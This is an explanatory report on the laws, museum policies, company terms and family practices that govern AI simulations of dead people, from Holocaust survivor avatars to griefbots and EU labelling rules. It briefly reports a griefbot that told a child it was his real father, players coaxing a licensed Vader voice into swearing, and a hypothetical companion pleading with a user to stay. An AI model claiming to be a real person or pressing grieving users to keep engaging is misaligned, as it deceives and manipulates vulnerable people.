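The EU's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to the dead, but member states may make their own rules (recital 27). France lets people leave directions about what happens to their data after death. Denmark extends data protection for ten years after a death. Germany has long required relatives' consent to publish a person's portrait for ten years after that person dies, a period that ended for Jeanette Wolff in 1986. The regulation still protects living people whose messages appear in a dead person's chats, at least when a company processes them.

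China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue anyone who infringes the person's likeness, reputation or privacy. The same article protects the body, so it roughly matches Öhman and Floridi's analogy. Other close relatives may sue only if none of those is left, and the protection ends when no close relatives remain. The code also bars people from forging a likeness with information technology, and it extends the rules on likeness to the voice. Qiao Renliang's parents therefore had a legal basis for their complaint. A grandson who makes a griefbot of his grandparent faces little legal risk unless a relative who can sue, such as his mother or aunt, objects.

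These rules on imitation require a realistic voice or face, except where a Chinese family can complain about reputation or privacy. An AI version of Bourdain's voice reading lines he wrote would therefore count as a replica, while a text chatbot that gives a dead woman a new false memory every evening would not. Where the American rules apply, they mostly leave the decision to the dead person's heirs, who are also the people most likely to want a griefbot.

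People with valuable names can restrict how their likeness is used after they die. The actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014, left the rights in his likeness to a charitable foundation and barred their exploitation for 25 years. The woman from the munitions factory could write her grandson a letter saying which of the four things he may do with her words and voice, but in most places he would have no legal duty to follow it.

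## Rules that museums and archives have adopted

The strictest rule that museums follow is that a survivor's replies may contain only words the survivor actually said. In January 2025 the Museum of Jewish Heritage in New York opened *Survivor Stories*, an installation and website where people can question ten Holocaust survivors, then aged 90 to 98. Rahmanan's *A new interactive installation lets you have a conversation* quotes a press release in which the museum promised that its software "does not interpret, imagine, manipulate nor generate new or composite responses". The USC Shoah Foundation and USC Libraries were partners in the project. USC Libraries similarly describes the replies in its other survivor archive, Voices of Survival, as "taken directly from video interviews". None of the three institutions seems to have announced a change of position, or a trial of generated answers,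 in 2025 or 2026.

The word "composite" matters because an editor can mislead people without inventing anything. If a survivor said "I was never frightened of the work, only of the foreman", cutting the sentence after "frightened" would leave a false statement in her own words. Mann Publications' *Museum of Jewish Heritage Launches New AI Installation and Web Resource* explains that the New York software plays each answer unedited. It may respond to one question with clips from several survivors, but each clip is one survivor's own answer.

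The promise describes how the installation works now but doesn't rule out other uses of the footage later. Hours of clear speech from one person are well suited to making a voice clone, so a museum that wants the rule to last would put it in its agreement with the survivor.

The promise also covers survivors' words more than museums' images of them. *Tell Me, Inge*, a 2023 project by Meta and StoryFile, combines the survivor Inge Auerbacher's recorded answers with 3D animations. Auerbacher and her relatives worked on it with oral historians, so she could object to anything that looked wrong. Other projects have been less careful. In Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues' *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (2026), the historian Jana Keck describes synthetic pictures and videos of survivors as children, which their makers derived from photographs of the survivors as adults. According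 to Keck, exhibitions rarely label such images clearly.

### What the written guidance asks for

The written guidance is looser than the New York museum's rule. The most detailed text is Makhortykh's *AI and the Holocaust* (2024), which UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress commissioned. He warns about fabricated testimony, and about the "liar's dividend": once people know that software can fake a recording, a denier can dismiss a real one just by suggesting that software made it. But he doesn't call for a ban on generated survivors. He advises museums and archives to:

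- keep digitising their collections, partly to give developers better training data
- write guidelines on what information AI systems should use when they retrieve or generate answers, and on copyright and victims' privacy
- adopt AI that helps people find material or learn in new ways
- teach researchers how the institution's AI affects their search results

In his advice on guidelines, Makhortykh assumes that some of these systems will generate answers. He asks developers to consult survivors, descendants and historians, and to attach cryptographically signed metadata to generated media so that people can identify it. He tells teachers to use "extreme caution" with generated lesson materials and to avoid virtual-reality simulations of the camps. He also suggests that pupils could use AI to visualise part of a survivor's testimony, as long as they discuss the limits of this. He gives no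 rule on whether an avatar may say even one sentence that the real person never said.

Walden and Marrison's *Recommendations for Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Holocaust Memory* (2023) came out of workshops at the University of Sussex led by Victoria Grace Walden, who now publishes as Richardson-Walden. It lists ten recommendations and suggests who should act on each. Most concern resources: funders should pay for long-term digital work instead of one-off projects, institutions should give technical staff the same job security as curators, and researchers should map out the essential facts that training data must get right. Only one is addressed to technology companies, which should draw on the expertise of Holocaust and genocide scholars. In the discussions behind the list, participants agreed that humans should always be "in the loop" and that any project must be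 open about how reliable its system is, but they didn't settle whether a system may speak as a survivor.

Richardson-Walden has since become more pointed. According to Computer Weekly, her lab told the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, that mainstream models lack "good data" about the Holocaust. The Digital Holocaust Memory Project reports that she also wants institutions to decide what they hope to achieve before they ask what AI is good for. A museum that followed her advice might well decide against an avatar, but she leaves that choice to the museum.

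The IHRA's 2019 teaching recommendations warn against role play in which pupils imagine that they were in the Holocaust, because this can trivialise what happened. The warning is about children pretending to be victims, but a museum could reasonably ask why software should be allowed to do the same. The alliance held a conference on AI in London in December 2024. IHRA (2024) reports that in the same week it launched recommendations on teaching the genocide of the Roma, which all 35 member countries endorsed, so its members are able to agree on teaching guidance. Delegates discussed ethical standards for AI in Holocaust education again in June 2026, according to the Simon Wiesenthal Center's *First Plenary Meeting of the Argentine Presidency of IHRA* (2026). The alliance does not seem to have adopted a standard since then.

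The German memorials addressed their open letter of January 2026 to social media platforms, not museums. Besides labels and an end to payments, the signatories, who include Arolsen Archives, want users to be able to report distorted history as misinformation, and they offer to help platforms improve detection. CTV News reports that the German government backed their call. The signatories wrote that they are "not opposed to digital forms of remembrance" and that society still has to develop ethical standards for AI. Their demand that platforms label generated content "without exception" would also cover clips that memorials post of their own talking avatars.

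In autumn 2026, a joint statement by 52 states at the UN Human Rights Council called for stronger action against antisemitism spread through AI. San Diego Jewish World's *52 U.N. members call for strong measures* (2026) carries the World Jewish Congress's announcement.

None of these texts binds anyone. UNESCO printed a notice in Makhortykh's report that the opinions in it don't commit the organisation, and Walden and Marrison present theirs as the start of a longer conversation in which participants disagreed. Platforms can ignore an open letter. The New York museum's promise probably has more practical force than the others, because a visitor who caught the software inventing an answer could hold the museum to it.

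The guidance also comes from a small group of people. Makhortykh drafted the UNESCO report, helped lead the Sussex project and co-wrote the fullest analysis of when generated survivor avatars might be acceptable. He may be right each time, but a museum shouldn't count the three documents as independent opinions.

### Museums that write new lines for the dead

The Dalí Museum in St Petersburg, Florida, has used both scripted and unscripted AI versions of Salvador Dalí. For *Dalí Lives* (2019), an actor performed short segments, and software trained on old footage replaced the actor's face with Dalí's. Staff could approve every line before a visitor heard it. They cannot do so for *Ask Dalí* (2024), in which visitors ask questions through a copy of the artist's lobster telephone and a language model that draws on his writings answers in a cloned voice. The museum advertises both as AI.

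The Musée d'Orsay's van Gogh chatbot appeared at an exhibition about the painter's last months. The start-up Jumbo Mana built it from about 900 of his letters and from early biographies. Visitors often asked why he had killed himself, and the developers steered those conversations towards resilience, with the chatbot urging people to cling to life. They had good reason to, since a careless answer about suicide could endanger a listener. But this advice was close to the opposite of what van Gogh is known to have said. His brother Theo, who was at his bedside, wrote that the dying Vincent had told him the sadness would last forever. The chatbot could have declined to answer, or a curator's voice could have taken over.

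Topics like this present designers with a dilemma, which a columnist in The Daily Wildcat, the University of Arizona's student newspaper, describes using a simulated Thomas Jefferson. The simulation must either misrepresent Jefferson by softening his views on slavery or say things no museum wants a child to hear from a friendly on-screen character.

Expert review of a fixed script doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In 2025 the White House and PragerU, a conservative media organisation, opened the Founders Museum, with 40 AI-generated videos of figures from the American Revolution. PragerU's chief executive, Marissa Streit, said that White House experts and PragerU scholars had worked on the videos using widely referenced historical sources, according to GBH's *Founders Museum from White House and PragerU blurs history, AI-generated fiction* (2025). But the museum's John Adams tells viewers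 that "Facts do not care about your feelings", a favourite phrase of the PragerU presenter Ben Shapiro, according to Bunk.

The real Adams told a Boston jury in 1770 that facts are stubborn things, and that nobody's wishes or passions can alter them. The slogan is similar enough that a viewer who half remembers the speech could mistake it for a quotation. Brendan Gillis of the American Historical Association complains that it is "not always clear" which words the figures said or wrote and which a scriptwriter supplied. Printing the sources beside the script would have addressed his complaint, and might have led someone to replace the slogan with Adams's better line.

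The Weitzman National Museum of American Jewish History in Philadelphia covered the same period in 2026 with *The First Salute*, an exhibition about the Caribbean island of St Eustatius, whose Dutch governor, Johannes de Graaff, returned an American ship's salute in November 1776. Its curator, Josh Perelman, worked with the media agency Lorem Ipsum, and blooloop's *Reanimating the revolution* (2026) describes a mixture of more than 100 artefacts, conventional film, computer graphics and generative AI. "Generative AI" is too broad a label for an exhibition like this, because it covers both software that draws a harbour and software that writes what the governor said that day, which does much more damage to the record.

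None of these museums seems to have published a list of topics its AI system won't discuss or the names of people who review the answers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone at the Dalí Museum reads what its AI Dalí has told visitors.

### Named stewards and continuing review

Ailias, a company that supplies talking historical figures, has proposed a more systematic approach in a sponsored article, Hardaker's *When Historical Figures Speak Again, Stewardship Cannot End at Launch* (2026). Before the opening, the museum would decide which experts approve the figure's knowledge, which sources count as reliable, and how much weight to give the family's version. Each figure would have named stewards, and curators would keep reviewing it after the opening. The figure would distinguish what historians know from what others have attributed to the person, and would sometimes say that there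 isn't enough evidence to answer.

These proposals are sensible, and better than anything the museums above have made public. But they come from a vendor, which gains if customers accept that they should manage conversation rather than avoid it. The article rejects both unrestricted generation and a menu of recorded answers in favour of "governed conversation". It also concedes that if every reply is cautious, visitors lose the sense of meeting a person. The company sells that sense, so its stewards would be under some pressure to minimise caution.

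Reviewing the answers is also difficult. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 500 visitors a day each ask six questions, and one answer in 200 attributes something unsupported to the dead person. The system would give 3,000 answers a day, 15 of them with unsupported attributions. A curator who spent 20 seconds on each answer would need almost 17 hours to read them all. If she spent 50 minutes a day reading a random 150, she would find none of the errors on nearly half of all days. When she did find one, the visitor who heard it would usually have left.

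By contrast, the staff of a recorded-answer archive only have to check the words in Pinchas Gutter's 1,700 clips once, but they have to keep checking whether the system matches questions to the right clips.

### Why some museums generate and others refuse

Museums are more protective of Holocaust survivors than of painters. A few examples, not a systematic survey, suggest a more mundane reason for this than the atrocity or concern about deniers.

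| Who speaks | Available for filming | Speaks about mass atrocity | Faces organised denial | New words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holocaust survivors in New York | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| US war veterans in New Orleans | Yes | Not mainly | No | No |
| Jeanette Wolff | No, died 1976 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Salvador Dalí | No, died 1989 | No | No | Yes |
| Vincent van Gogh | No, died 1890 | No | No | Yes |
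| John Adams | No, died 1826 | No | No | Yes |

The National WWII Museum in New Orleans matches visitors' questions to answers that veterans recorded, even though it doesn't have to worry about people denying D-Day. Its vice president, Peter Crean, explains the system in Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI-Aided Virtual Conversations with WWII Vets Are Latest Feature*. The Art Newspaper's *American Second World War museum uses AI to tell veterans' stories* (2023) mentions similar archives of survivors of the Tulsa race massacre and of Lawson Sakai, a Japanese American soldier. Everyone in these archives recorded their own answers while alive.

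The number of years since a death explains less about how people react. Wolff died 13 years before Dalí, yet her avatar, made by a political party, was called sacrilege, while Dalí's is a visitor attraction. Atrocity and denial probably explain the difference. Surviving relatives could push a museum either way, since some families object to simulations and others, like Joaquin Oliver's parents, commission them.

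If this is right, the rule against new words has been easy to follow so far, because a museum that can film a survivor for a week has little reason to invent her answers. The rule will be harder to follow when no survivors are left and visitors keep asking questions that nobody asked on camera. The team behind Abba Naor's archive in Munich refused to synthesise such answers, but he was still alive, so they could in principle have filmed him again.

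A better reason for the rule than convenience is that visitors listen to a survivor partly to learn what happened, while most people who pick up Dalí's lobster telephone want to be entertained. An invented remark about melting clocks does little harm. A museum could therefore apply the strict rule to anyone it presents as a source on events, however long ago they died. The rule would then cover Adams on the Revolution and a survivor on Auschwitz, but it would cover Dalí only if he recounted events such as the Spanish Civil War.

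### The case for a carefully built survivor avatar

*Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, by Atay Kozlovski and Makhortykh, starts from what museums stand to lose. The last witnesses are dying, many people know little about the Holocaust, and denial spreads easily online. Archives have put thousands of interviews on the internet, but Kozlovski and Makhortykh doubt that access alone is enough to protect the memory of the victims. They take up a test by the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, who would permit a simulation of a person when five conditions hold:

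1. The person has given informed consent to its creation and continuing use.
2. It has at least some positive value.
3. People who deal with it know what it is.
4. Its makers have taken suitable steps against harm.
5. Nothing about the situation calls for the real person to be present.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh think the second condition is too weak, given the harm AI systems do to the environment and to the workers who label their data. They also ask whether someone can withdraw consent later, and whether there are kinds of simulation that nobody can truly consent to.

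The first four conditions look achievable for a 95-year-old survivor who wants an avatar, if she spends months correcting its replies, historians test it, and the museum puts a notice beside the screen. Her consent would be far clearer than anything on a 1996 release form. Past experience also somewhat supports allowing such an avatar. In the collection by Lee and colleagues, Robert Ehrenreich and Michael Haley Goldman recall that for more than 40 years experts have predicted dire effects from new ways of representing the Holocaust, including novels, films and Dimensions in Testimony. Teachers and museums couldn't stop these new forms, but they found ways to limit the worst problems. Ehrenreich and Haley Goldman worry more about generative AI, because it reaches people who never chose to watch a film or open a book.

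The fifth condition is the hardest to meet. Kozlovski and Makhortykh illustrate it with a 2024 Google advertisement in which a father asks a chatbot to help his daughter write to an athlete she admires. Viewers objected, because a fan letter is supposed to come from the fan. The source seems to matter even more clearly in testimony, since people question a survivor, rather than consult an encyclopedia, because she was there.

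Defenders can answer that she isn't present in a recorded archive either. Todd Presner and his team at UCLA partly agree. In the same collection, they describe Dimensions in Testimony as producing the "vibe" of a conversation with the dead. But people created that feeling through careful interviewing, and real answers support it. They argue that when a language model produces a similar feeling, its accuracy is "coincidental, not foundational".

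Even with careful preparation and the responsible development that Makhortykh asks for, the model has to guess when a visitor asks about something the survivor never considered. Her months of corrections make the guess more plausible, but it still isn't her answer. The preparation helps most with replies she has read and approved, which are her own statements, and the museum might as well film her saying those.

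Translation may be the best use for the technology. A survivor who speaks only Hungarian could approve 1,000 answers, and software could then deliver them in Portuguese, in her voice, to a school in Brazil. The New York museum's rule would seem to forbid this because the Portuguese words would be new, but subtitles also add new words and are widely accepted. A translator could check every line in advance, and a pupil who doubted a line could consult the Hungarian original.

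## Rules that companies and families have adopted

Because the Museum of Jewish Heritage runs its own exhibit, it can promise that the software invents nothing. Families usually depend on a company, whose terms of service cover payment, ownership and liability but rarely limit what the software may say when speaking as the dead person. Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska told Science News in 2024 that providers were making "totally arbitrary decisions" about what is acceptable, and their terms still differ widely.

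### What four services offer

The table uses HereAfter's help page, StoryFile's *Terms of Service* (2024), and two documents from Uare.ai, the company formerly called Eternos: *Our Vision* and *Biometric Notice & Consent* (2026). The row on 2wai relies on what its chief executive, Mason Geyser, says in Baxter's *If you could speak to your dead grandmother forever, would you?*

| Service | Replies | Who supplies the material | What happens to it later |
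|---|---|---|---|
| HereAfter | Replayed | Normally the person, while alive | The company is closing, and account holders can request recordings |
| StoryFile | Replayed | The person, on video | 30 days to retrieve data after termination, with no duty to delete it |
| Uare.ai | Generated | The person, whose identity the company checks | The owner can export or delete it |
| 2wai | Generated, with an option to allow only verbatim words | Whoever creates the avatar | The company says it will never delete an avatar |

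You, Only Virtual, Project December, Super Brain and Silicon Intelligence also generate replies, and all four let a relative start after the death.

2wai's verbatim option is unusual. If it works as Geyser describes, a family could use it to stop the avatar from extrapolating. But somebody has to turn it on, and a grandchild who talks to the avatar later may not know whether anyone did. The app also needs very little material to create an avatar. Axios' *Hollywood duo wants you to own your AI self* (2025) reports that 2wai promised to clone a person in under three minutes, and an avatar restricted to three minutes of someone's words could say very little.

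Age limits vary too. StoryFile and Uare.ai require customers to be 18, but one family's ten-year-old talks to a simulation made with You, Only Virtual a few times a week.

### When a service closes or changes hands

HereAfter told customers that if it ever had to close, everyone would get the chance to download their recordings. In an undated notice, *It's time for us to say goodbye*, the company now invites account holders to request them by email. Listeners had free accounts of their own, and the notice doesn't specify whether a daughter with only a listener's account can request her dead mother's recordings. Further down the same page, a customer's testimonial still reads, "My family will always have the ability for me to answer their questions." Some customers had paid a larger sum up front so that they would never have to pay again.

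A family that gets the files in time loses the software that matched questions to stories but keeps everything the mother said. If a service that generates replies closes, the family loses the simulation and keeps only what it uploaded. Losing the simulation may feel worse. *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?*, a 2026 feature reposted by the University of Georgia, quotes the grief specialist Melissa Lunardini's warning that a user may experience it as "losing that person twice". Losing the only copy of a recorded interview, however, does far more harm to the historical record.

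StoryFile came close to testing this when it filed for bankruptcy protection in 2024 (Archer, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the company owed about $4.5 million and planned a "fail-safe" that would give families their material if it folded. Key 7, an investment company, bought the assets instead. StoryFile's announcement (2025) promised new products and mentioned the veterans' installation in New Orleans, but made no commitment about recordings that families had already paid for.

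The terms StoryFile issued during the bankruptcy are weaker than a fail-safe. After termination, the company will make "reasonable efforts" to keep a customer's data available for 30 days. A family that misses the deadline may lose the recordings, but the company has no obligation to delete them and may keep them. Customers also need written permission to host the interactive version elsewhere.

The same terms give the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence to adapt a customer's content, including the person's name, voice and likeness, in connection with that customer's videos and to provide the service. A future owner could argue that this licence already allows it to add generated answers, much as an archive might argue from an old release form. An article in ThePrint warns that people who agree to a digital twin can't easily anticipate how later technology will use their data.

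Eternos's first client, Michael Bommer, was dying of colon cancer when his wife told him she would miss being able to ask him questions. He spent 25 hours talking to the system about his life and views. According to The American Bazaar, Eternos founder Robert LoCascio later found that most people interested in the company weren't preparing for death, so he turned it into a general "personal AI" company. The renamed company tells customers that their AI is built only on their own data, but that can hardly be the whole explanation, because 25 hours of one man's talk isn't enough to teach a model fluent English.

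Uare.ai's rule on voices fits a legacy service badly. The company promises to destroy voiceprints and face measurements within three years of "your last interaction with the Services", following an Illinois privacy law. If "your" means the person whose voice it is, a dead woman's replica would have to lose its voice within three years of her last using the service. If her grandson's conversations with the replica count as her interactions, it could keep the voice for as long as he went on talking to it. The notice doesn't make clear which reading is right. A customer can delete the replica sooner, but the company's help page *Delete Your Individual AI or Account* warns that this is irreversible, so it would be wise for customers to decide before they die who else may delete it.

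Geyser promised Baxter that 2wai would never hold a grandmother "ransom" by deleting her avatar when a family stops paying. But conversations cost the company money, so it will charge for talk time. A family that can't pay would still have an avatar but might not be able to talk to it. When Baxter asked how someone could keep a favourite bedtime story, Geyser suggested recording the screen. The recording would look much like an old video call, and it might not show whether the grandmother ever told that story.

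### Proof of authority

None of these services seems to publish a rule requiring relatives to provide a will, a death certificate or the consent of the dead person's other children. StoryFile has customers promise that they hold the necessary rights. Facebook accepts a death certificate when a relative asks it to mark a profile as "Remembering", so a family may need more paperwork to memorialize a dead person's account than to create a simulation of that person.

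Uare.ai's stricter check requires the person enrolling to be the person depicted. Applied consistently, it would rule out any replica that a relative starts after the person's death, even one the person had asked for in writing. ElevenLabs, a speech company, has a similar test for its most faithful voice clones, in which the speaker reads a prompt aloud. For a quicker clone, the customer only has to confirm that they have the right to make it.

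Checks like these were designed to stop people from impersonating the living. They protect the dead only when a company applies them without exceptions. Even then they cover only faces and voices, so a relative can still paste a description of the dead person into a chatbot and have it speak as them.

### Griefbots on general-purpose platforms

Many people do exactly that, with general assistants such as ChatGPT or ByteDance's Doubao, whose makers wrote their rules with other uses in mind.

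OpenAI's *Service Terms* forbid customers of one voice tool from reproducing "any person's voice without express consent and all necessary rights", and require them to disclose that the speech is AI-generated. The clause has no exception for the dead, though a family would probably argue that it can consent on a dead parent's behalf. It doesn't apply to text, so it doesn't stop someone from typing instructions for a simulated father into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* allow users as young as 13 with a parent's permission, so a bereaved teenager could make a griefbot in ChatGPT but not open an account at Uare.ai.

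Google's policy on generative AI bars people from impersonating anyone, "living or dead", without disclosure if they intend to deceive. The rule covers something like the Duwaraka video but not private griefbots, because a widower who knows he is talking to software isn't deceiving anyone.

Character.AI, where users make and share chatbots, also prohibits impersonation, but a 2024 case shows that such a rule can do little until somebody complains. Drew Crecente's daughter Jennifer was murdered in 2006. In 2024, an alert on her name led him to a public chatbot that a stranger had made with her name and yearbook photograph. The company removed it after the family objected, but without the alert he might never have known about it. Character.AI's rule for minors is much firmer than any it has for the dead. Since November 2025, it has barred under-18s from open-ended chats.

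ByteDance doesn't seem to have a public rule about dead people. In February 2026 it restricted its video model Seedance 2.0 after a reviewer found that the model could produce something like his voice from a photograph of his face. It then required users who wanted a digital double to record themselves first. As with Uare.ai, this requirement excludes dead people only by accident and doesn't affect text chats. Draft rules from China's internet regulator in late 2025 would have directly barred companion services from simulating an elderly user's relatives.

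A company that makes general-purpose AI models can also change a griefbot without meaning to. When OpenAI retired several ChatGPT models in February 2026, some people with AI companions mourned them. If a griefbot that simulates a grandmother depends on such a model, its manner could change overnight, and the family would have no say.

### Sora and Martin Luther King Jr.

OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos, on 30 September 2025. A living person could appear in someone else's video only after recording a clip of themselves and giving permission. This rule did not protect people who had died, because OpenAI exempted historical figures.

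Users soon made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech, and others of him wrestling with Malcolm X. Robin Williams's daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. King's daughter Bernice publicly agreed and asked for the same. On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused depictions of him while it strengthened its safeguards, and that representatives of other dead public figures could ask it to block depictions of those figures.

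Letting people depict King without permission has some merit. Satirists and teachers have long done so, and OpenAI acknowledged the free speech interest. An estate's veto would block a careful reconstruction of a real speech as well as the videos with monkey noises. But the new rule was an opt-out, so families had to act to prevent depictions, even though most people in Iwasaki's survey were against being recreated at all. King's estate has lawyers and decades of practice in guarding his image, while the children of a lesser-known civil rights organiser may have neither. Opting out also could not remove copies of videos that users had already downloaded.

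In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app. The company's general usage policies still prohibit using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic, but they do not specify who can consent for the dead. If King's estate wants to keep him out of the next popular video app, it will have to start again with that app's maker.

### Meta's patent

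At the end of 2025 Meta received a patent on using a language model to simulate a person's social media activity while that person is away or after they die. The model would learn from the user's past posts, comments and likes, then respond to other people's content and messages. Business Insider reported in February 2026 that the patent's reasoning is that followers miss a user who stops posting, and that the effect on them is permanent if the user is dead.

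Meta said it had no plans to go ahead with what the patent describes, a statement also reported in the University of Georgia repost. The patent is weak evidence about Meta's intentions because companies patent many things they never build. Microsoft also has a patent on interactive avatars of the dead.

Likes that a program adds after a user dies are an unusually hard case for the record. A like shows other users that the person approved of a post, but it contains no words, so nobody would think to check it against a letter. The person's friends would see opinions she never held mixed in with ones she did. Facebook's present rule for memorialised accounts is much safer. It lets someone the user chose in advance look after the page, but not log in as the user or read old messages.

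### Estates that license a voice

For famous people, the decision usually falls to an estate that earns money by giving permission. In 2018, Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate let Ram Trucks use a recording of one of his sermons in a Super Bowl advertisement. The advertisement reversed his meaning even though the recording was genuine, because elsewhere in the same sermon he had criticised the way advertisers persuade people to buy things, including cars.

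In 2025 the online education company BBC Maestro released a writing course taught by a digital likeness of Agatha Christie, who died in 1976. An actress, Vivien Keene, performed the lessons, and software gave her Christie's face and voice. Scholars led by Mark Aldridge assembled the script from Christie's writings and interviews, and Christie's great-grandson James Prichard, who runs the family company, insisted that the words be hers. The makers named the actress, the scholars and the kinds of sources they had used, far more than the SPD disclosed for Jeanette Wolff.

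A student who wants to quote the lessons would still need to know where each sentence came from, since remarks from 1930 and 1970 can appear together as one piece of advice. Christie never taught such a course. Her family could license her words and her face, but her willingness to lecture is invented. She was so shy that she became president of the Detection Club, a society of crime writers, on condition that she wouldn't have to make speeches.

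Other estates license only a voice. In 2024 ElevenLabs added the voices of Judy Garland, James Dean and Laurence Olivier to an app that reads users' documents aloud. Because users choose the text, hardly anyone will mistake it for the performer's own views. This is a sensible limit provided the audio stays in the app.

An estate has less control when a model writes the words. In 2025 the game *Fortnite* added a Darth Vader character that could talk with players in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the year before. Jones had agreed to have his Vader voice cloned, and his family supported its use in the game. Within hours players got the character to swear, and the makers quickly released a fix. The harm was slight because Vader is fictional. An estate that licensed a dead politician's voice on the same terms would be approving statements before they were written.

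### What families do

Reporters have described perhaps a few dozen families, mostly those willing to talk publicly about their griefbots, so these accounts show what some families do but not what is usual.

Most people keep the simulation private and write much of it themselves. Anthony, a 55-year-old lab technician described in the University of Georgia repost, paid $30 to make a version of his cousin on Botify, a general companion app. He supplied memories and pictures and tried to get the accent right. Even people with a large archive end up adding their own material. A writer who tried several services says in Scientific American's *How AI Is Transforming the Grieving Process* that each one needed his own description of his father as well as letters.

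Doug Adams cloned his late mother's voice for a chatbot, using more than 100 of her TikTok videos, and uploaded the family's history so that the chatbot could act as the family historian. The voice seems excellent, down to her laugh. That likeness makes the arrangement riskier, because relatives who ask about a great-uncle will hear the answer as something she remembered. If Adams keeps the uploaded history where they can read it, they can at least check the answer against it.

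Some relatives leave out painful or shameful facts, as Li and Lan found, but others want to revisit old conflicts. The writer in Scientific American asked his simulated father why he had always been so selfish. The model, speaking as the father, replied that he had gone to war and was used to fighting for what he wanted, and added, "It's hard to unlearn things that kept you alive." The writer thought this sounded like his father and saw the old story differently. He may have reached a fairer view of his father, but the model supplied the motive, and he can't know whether his father would have given that explanation or any at all.

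The safest arrangement is to build the simulation while the person can still object. *My AI Mom* describes how the journalist David Kushner and his mother spent six months recording hundreds of her stories for an Eternos replica, which she can hear and complain about.

Jason and Melissa Gowin, who are both still alive, made simulations of themselves with You, Only Virtual after they fell seriously ill. When their son Jayce, now ten, asked "Robo-Dad" whether it was his real father, it answered yes, so his parents told it not to claim that. It has also repeated a lewd joke from Jason's comedy act and, in front of a reporter, got Jayce's age wrong by four years. His parents can correct these mistakes because Jason is there to notice them. If he had died, the mistakes would be harder to catch, and Jayce's weekly chats, which help train the simulation, would shape it with no correction from him.

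Several users limit how often they talk to a simulation, or stop altogether. Joshua Barbeau used his simulation of his fiancée for a few months and told readers he wouldn't recommend one to somebody still actively grieving. Justin Harrison, who founded You, Only Virtual, talks to the simulation of his mother once or twice a month, although his company's 2023 launch offered customers daily voice messages from the dead (YOV, 2023). A clinical psychologist whom Baxter interviewed thought a griefbot might work best as a short-term tool. She gives dying parents similar advice about the letters they leave. She thinks they should leave more for the early years and then let their families live without them.

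Anthony is thinking of cancelling his subscription. When he told the chatbot that he might let his cousin go, it replied that there might be "a kernel of wisdom" in that. A model trained to keep customers talking could instead have produced a plea to stay that sounded like his cousin.

Relatives do disagree, but their disagreements rarely settle anything. Anthony's family disliked the idea at first and accepted it over time. Harrison says he built a version of his mother "for me", not for everyone who knew her, which avoids a dispute only if the others don't mind. There is no established norm that a family could accuse someone of breaking. Most people would think it wrong to read a sister's sealed letters, but they don't yet agree about uploading her messages. Families are still deciding case by case, often after one member has already made the bot.

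Few people seem to leave instructions about the use of their likeness and voice after death. Kimberly Acquaviva, a professor of nursing, predicts in the University of Virginia's *How AI Is Changing the Way Humans Grieve* that griefbots will create interest in binding directives on the subject. She says she would be "vehemently opposed" to a simulation of herself. Her public statement is a good start, because her relatives can't later claim they didn't know.

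A will may not be the best place for such an instruction. In most American states, if someone has used a platform's own setting to choose who may handle an account after death, that choice overrides a will. A person who wants to keep her messages away from a griefbot should also check those settings. They control only access to her accounts, so a grandson would still have the messages she sent to his phone.

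## Whether disclosure works, and which designs keep record and invention apart

When companies and museums let software speak as a dead person, their usual safeguard is a label such as "AI-generated". A label could tell listeners four different things:

- that software made or altered what they are hearing
- that the person never said these words
- which source, if any, supports a given sentence
- who wrote the words or approved them

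The phrase "AI-generated" conveys only that software was involved, as some familiar cases show.

| What the audience heard | Does "AI-generated" apply? | Who composed the words |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony Bourdain's email in *Roadrunner* | Yes, to the voice | Bourdain |
| Christopher Pelkey's plea in court | Yes, to the face and voice | His sister |
| Joaquin Oliver's answers to Jim Acosta | Yes, to everything | Nobody |
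| Pinchas Gutter's "Yes" about Donald Trump | No | Gutter, answering a different question |

The same label would fit everything except Gutter's clip, which doesn't need it but still misrepresents him. On *Roadrunner*, the label might lead viewers to think a real email was invented.

Spitale and Germani want everyone who sees a simulation's output to know what it is, to prevent "any misunderstanding that the real person said or did those things". A notice that software produced the output may not be enough to prevent that misunderstanding. Judge Lang had just seen such a notice when he remarked that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence.

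### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. A later regulation postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that it did not change the substance of Article 50. Akin's *Guidelines on Transparency Obligations Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes one extension, to 2 December 2026, for systems that generate text, sound or pictures. That extension has now expired, and according to FEDIL's *AI Act update* it covered only systems already on the market.

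The act distinguishes providers, which develop a system, from deployers, who use it.

| Situation | Who has the duty | What they must disclose | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone talks to an AI system | Provider | That it is AI | When this is obvious |
| A system generates text, sound or pictures | Provider | That the output is artificial, in a mark that software can read | Minor editing |
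| A deployer makes a realistic fake image, recording or video | Professional deployer | That the content is artificial, in a notice people can see or hear | A lighter notice for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |
| A deployer publishes generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest | Deployer | That the text is artificial | A person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

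There are also exceptions for law enforcement. Violations can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. FEDIL adds that nobody has to label content published before the duties began.

The European Commission (2026) states in non-binding guidelines that a realistic fake can depict a dead person. Under the guidelines, a feature film with a replica of a dead actor may use the lighter notice, but realistic Holocaust scenes on social media may not. The ordinary rule applies to works that both inform and entertain. A talking avatar like Jeanette Wolff's, if made today, would therefore probably need a clear notice from the start, and a line in the terms of use would not be enough.

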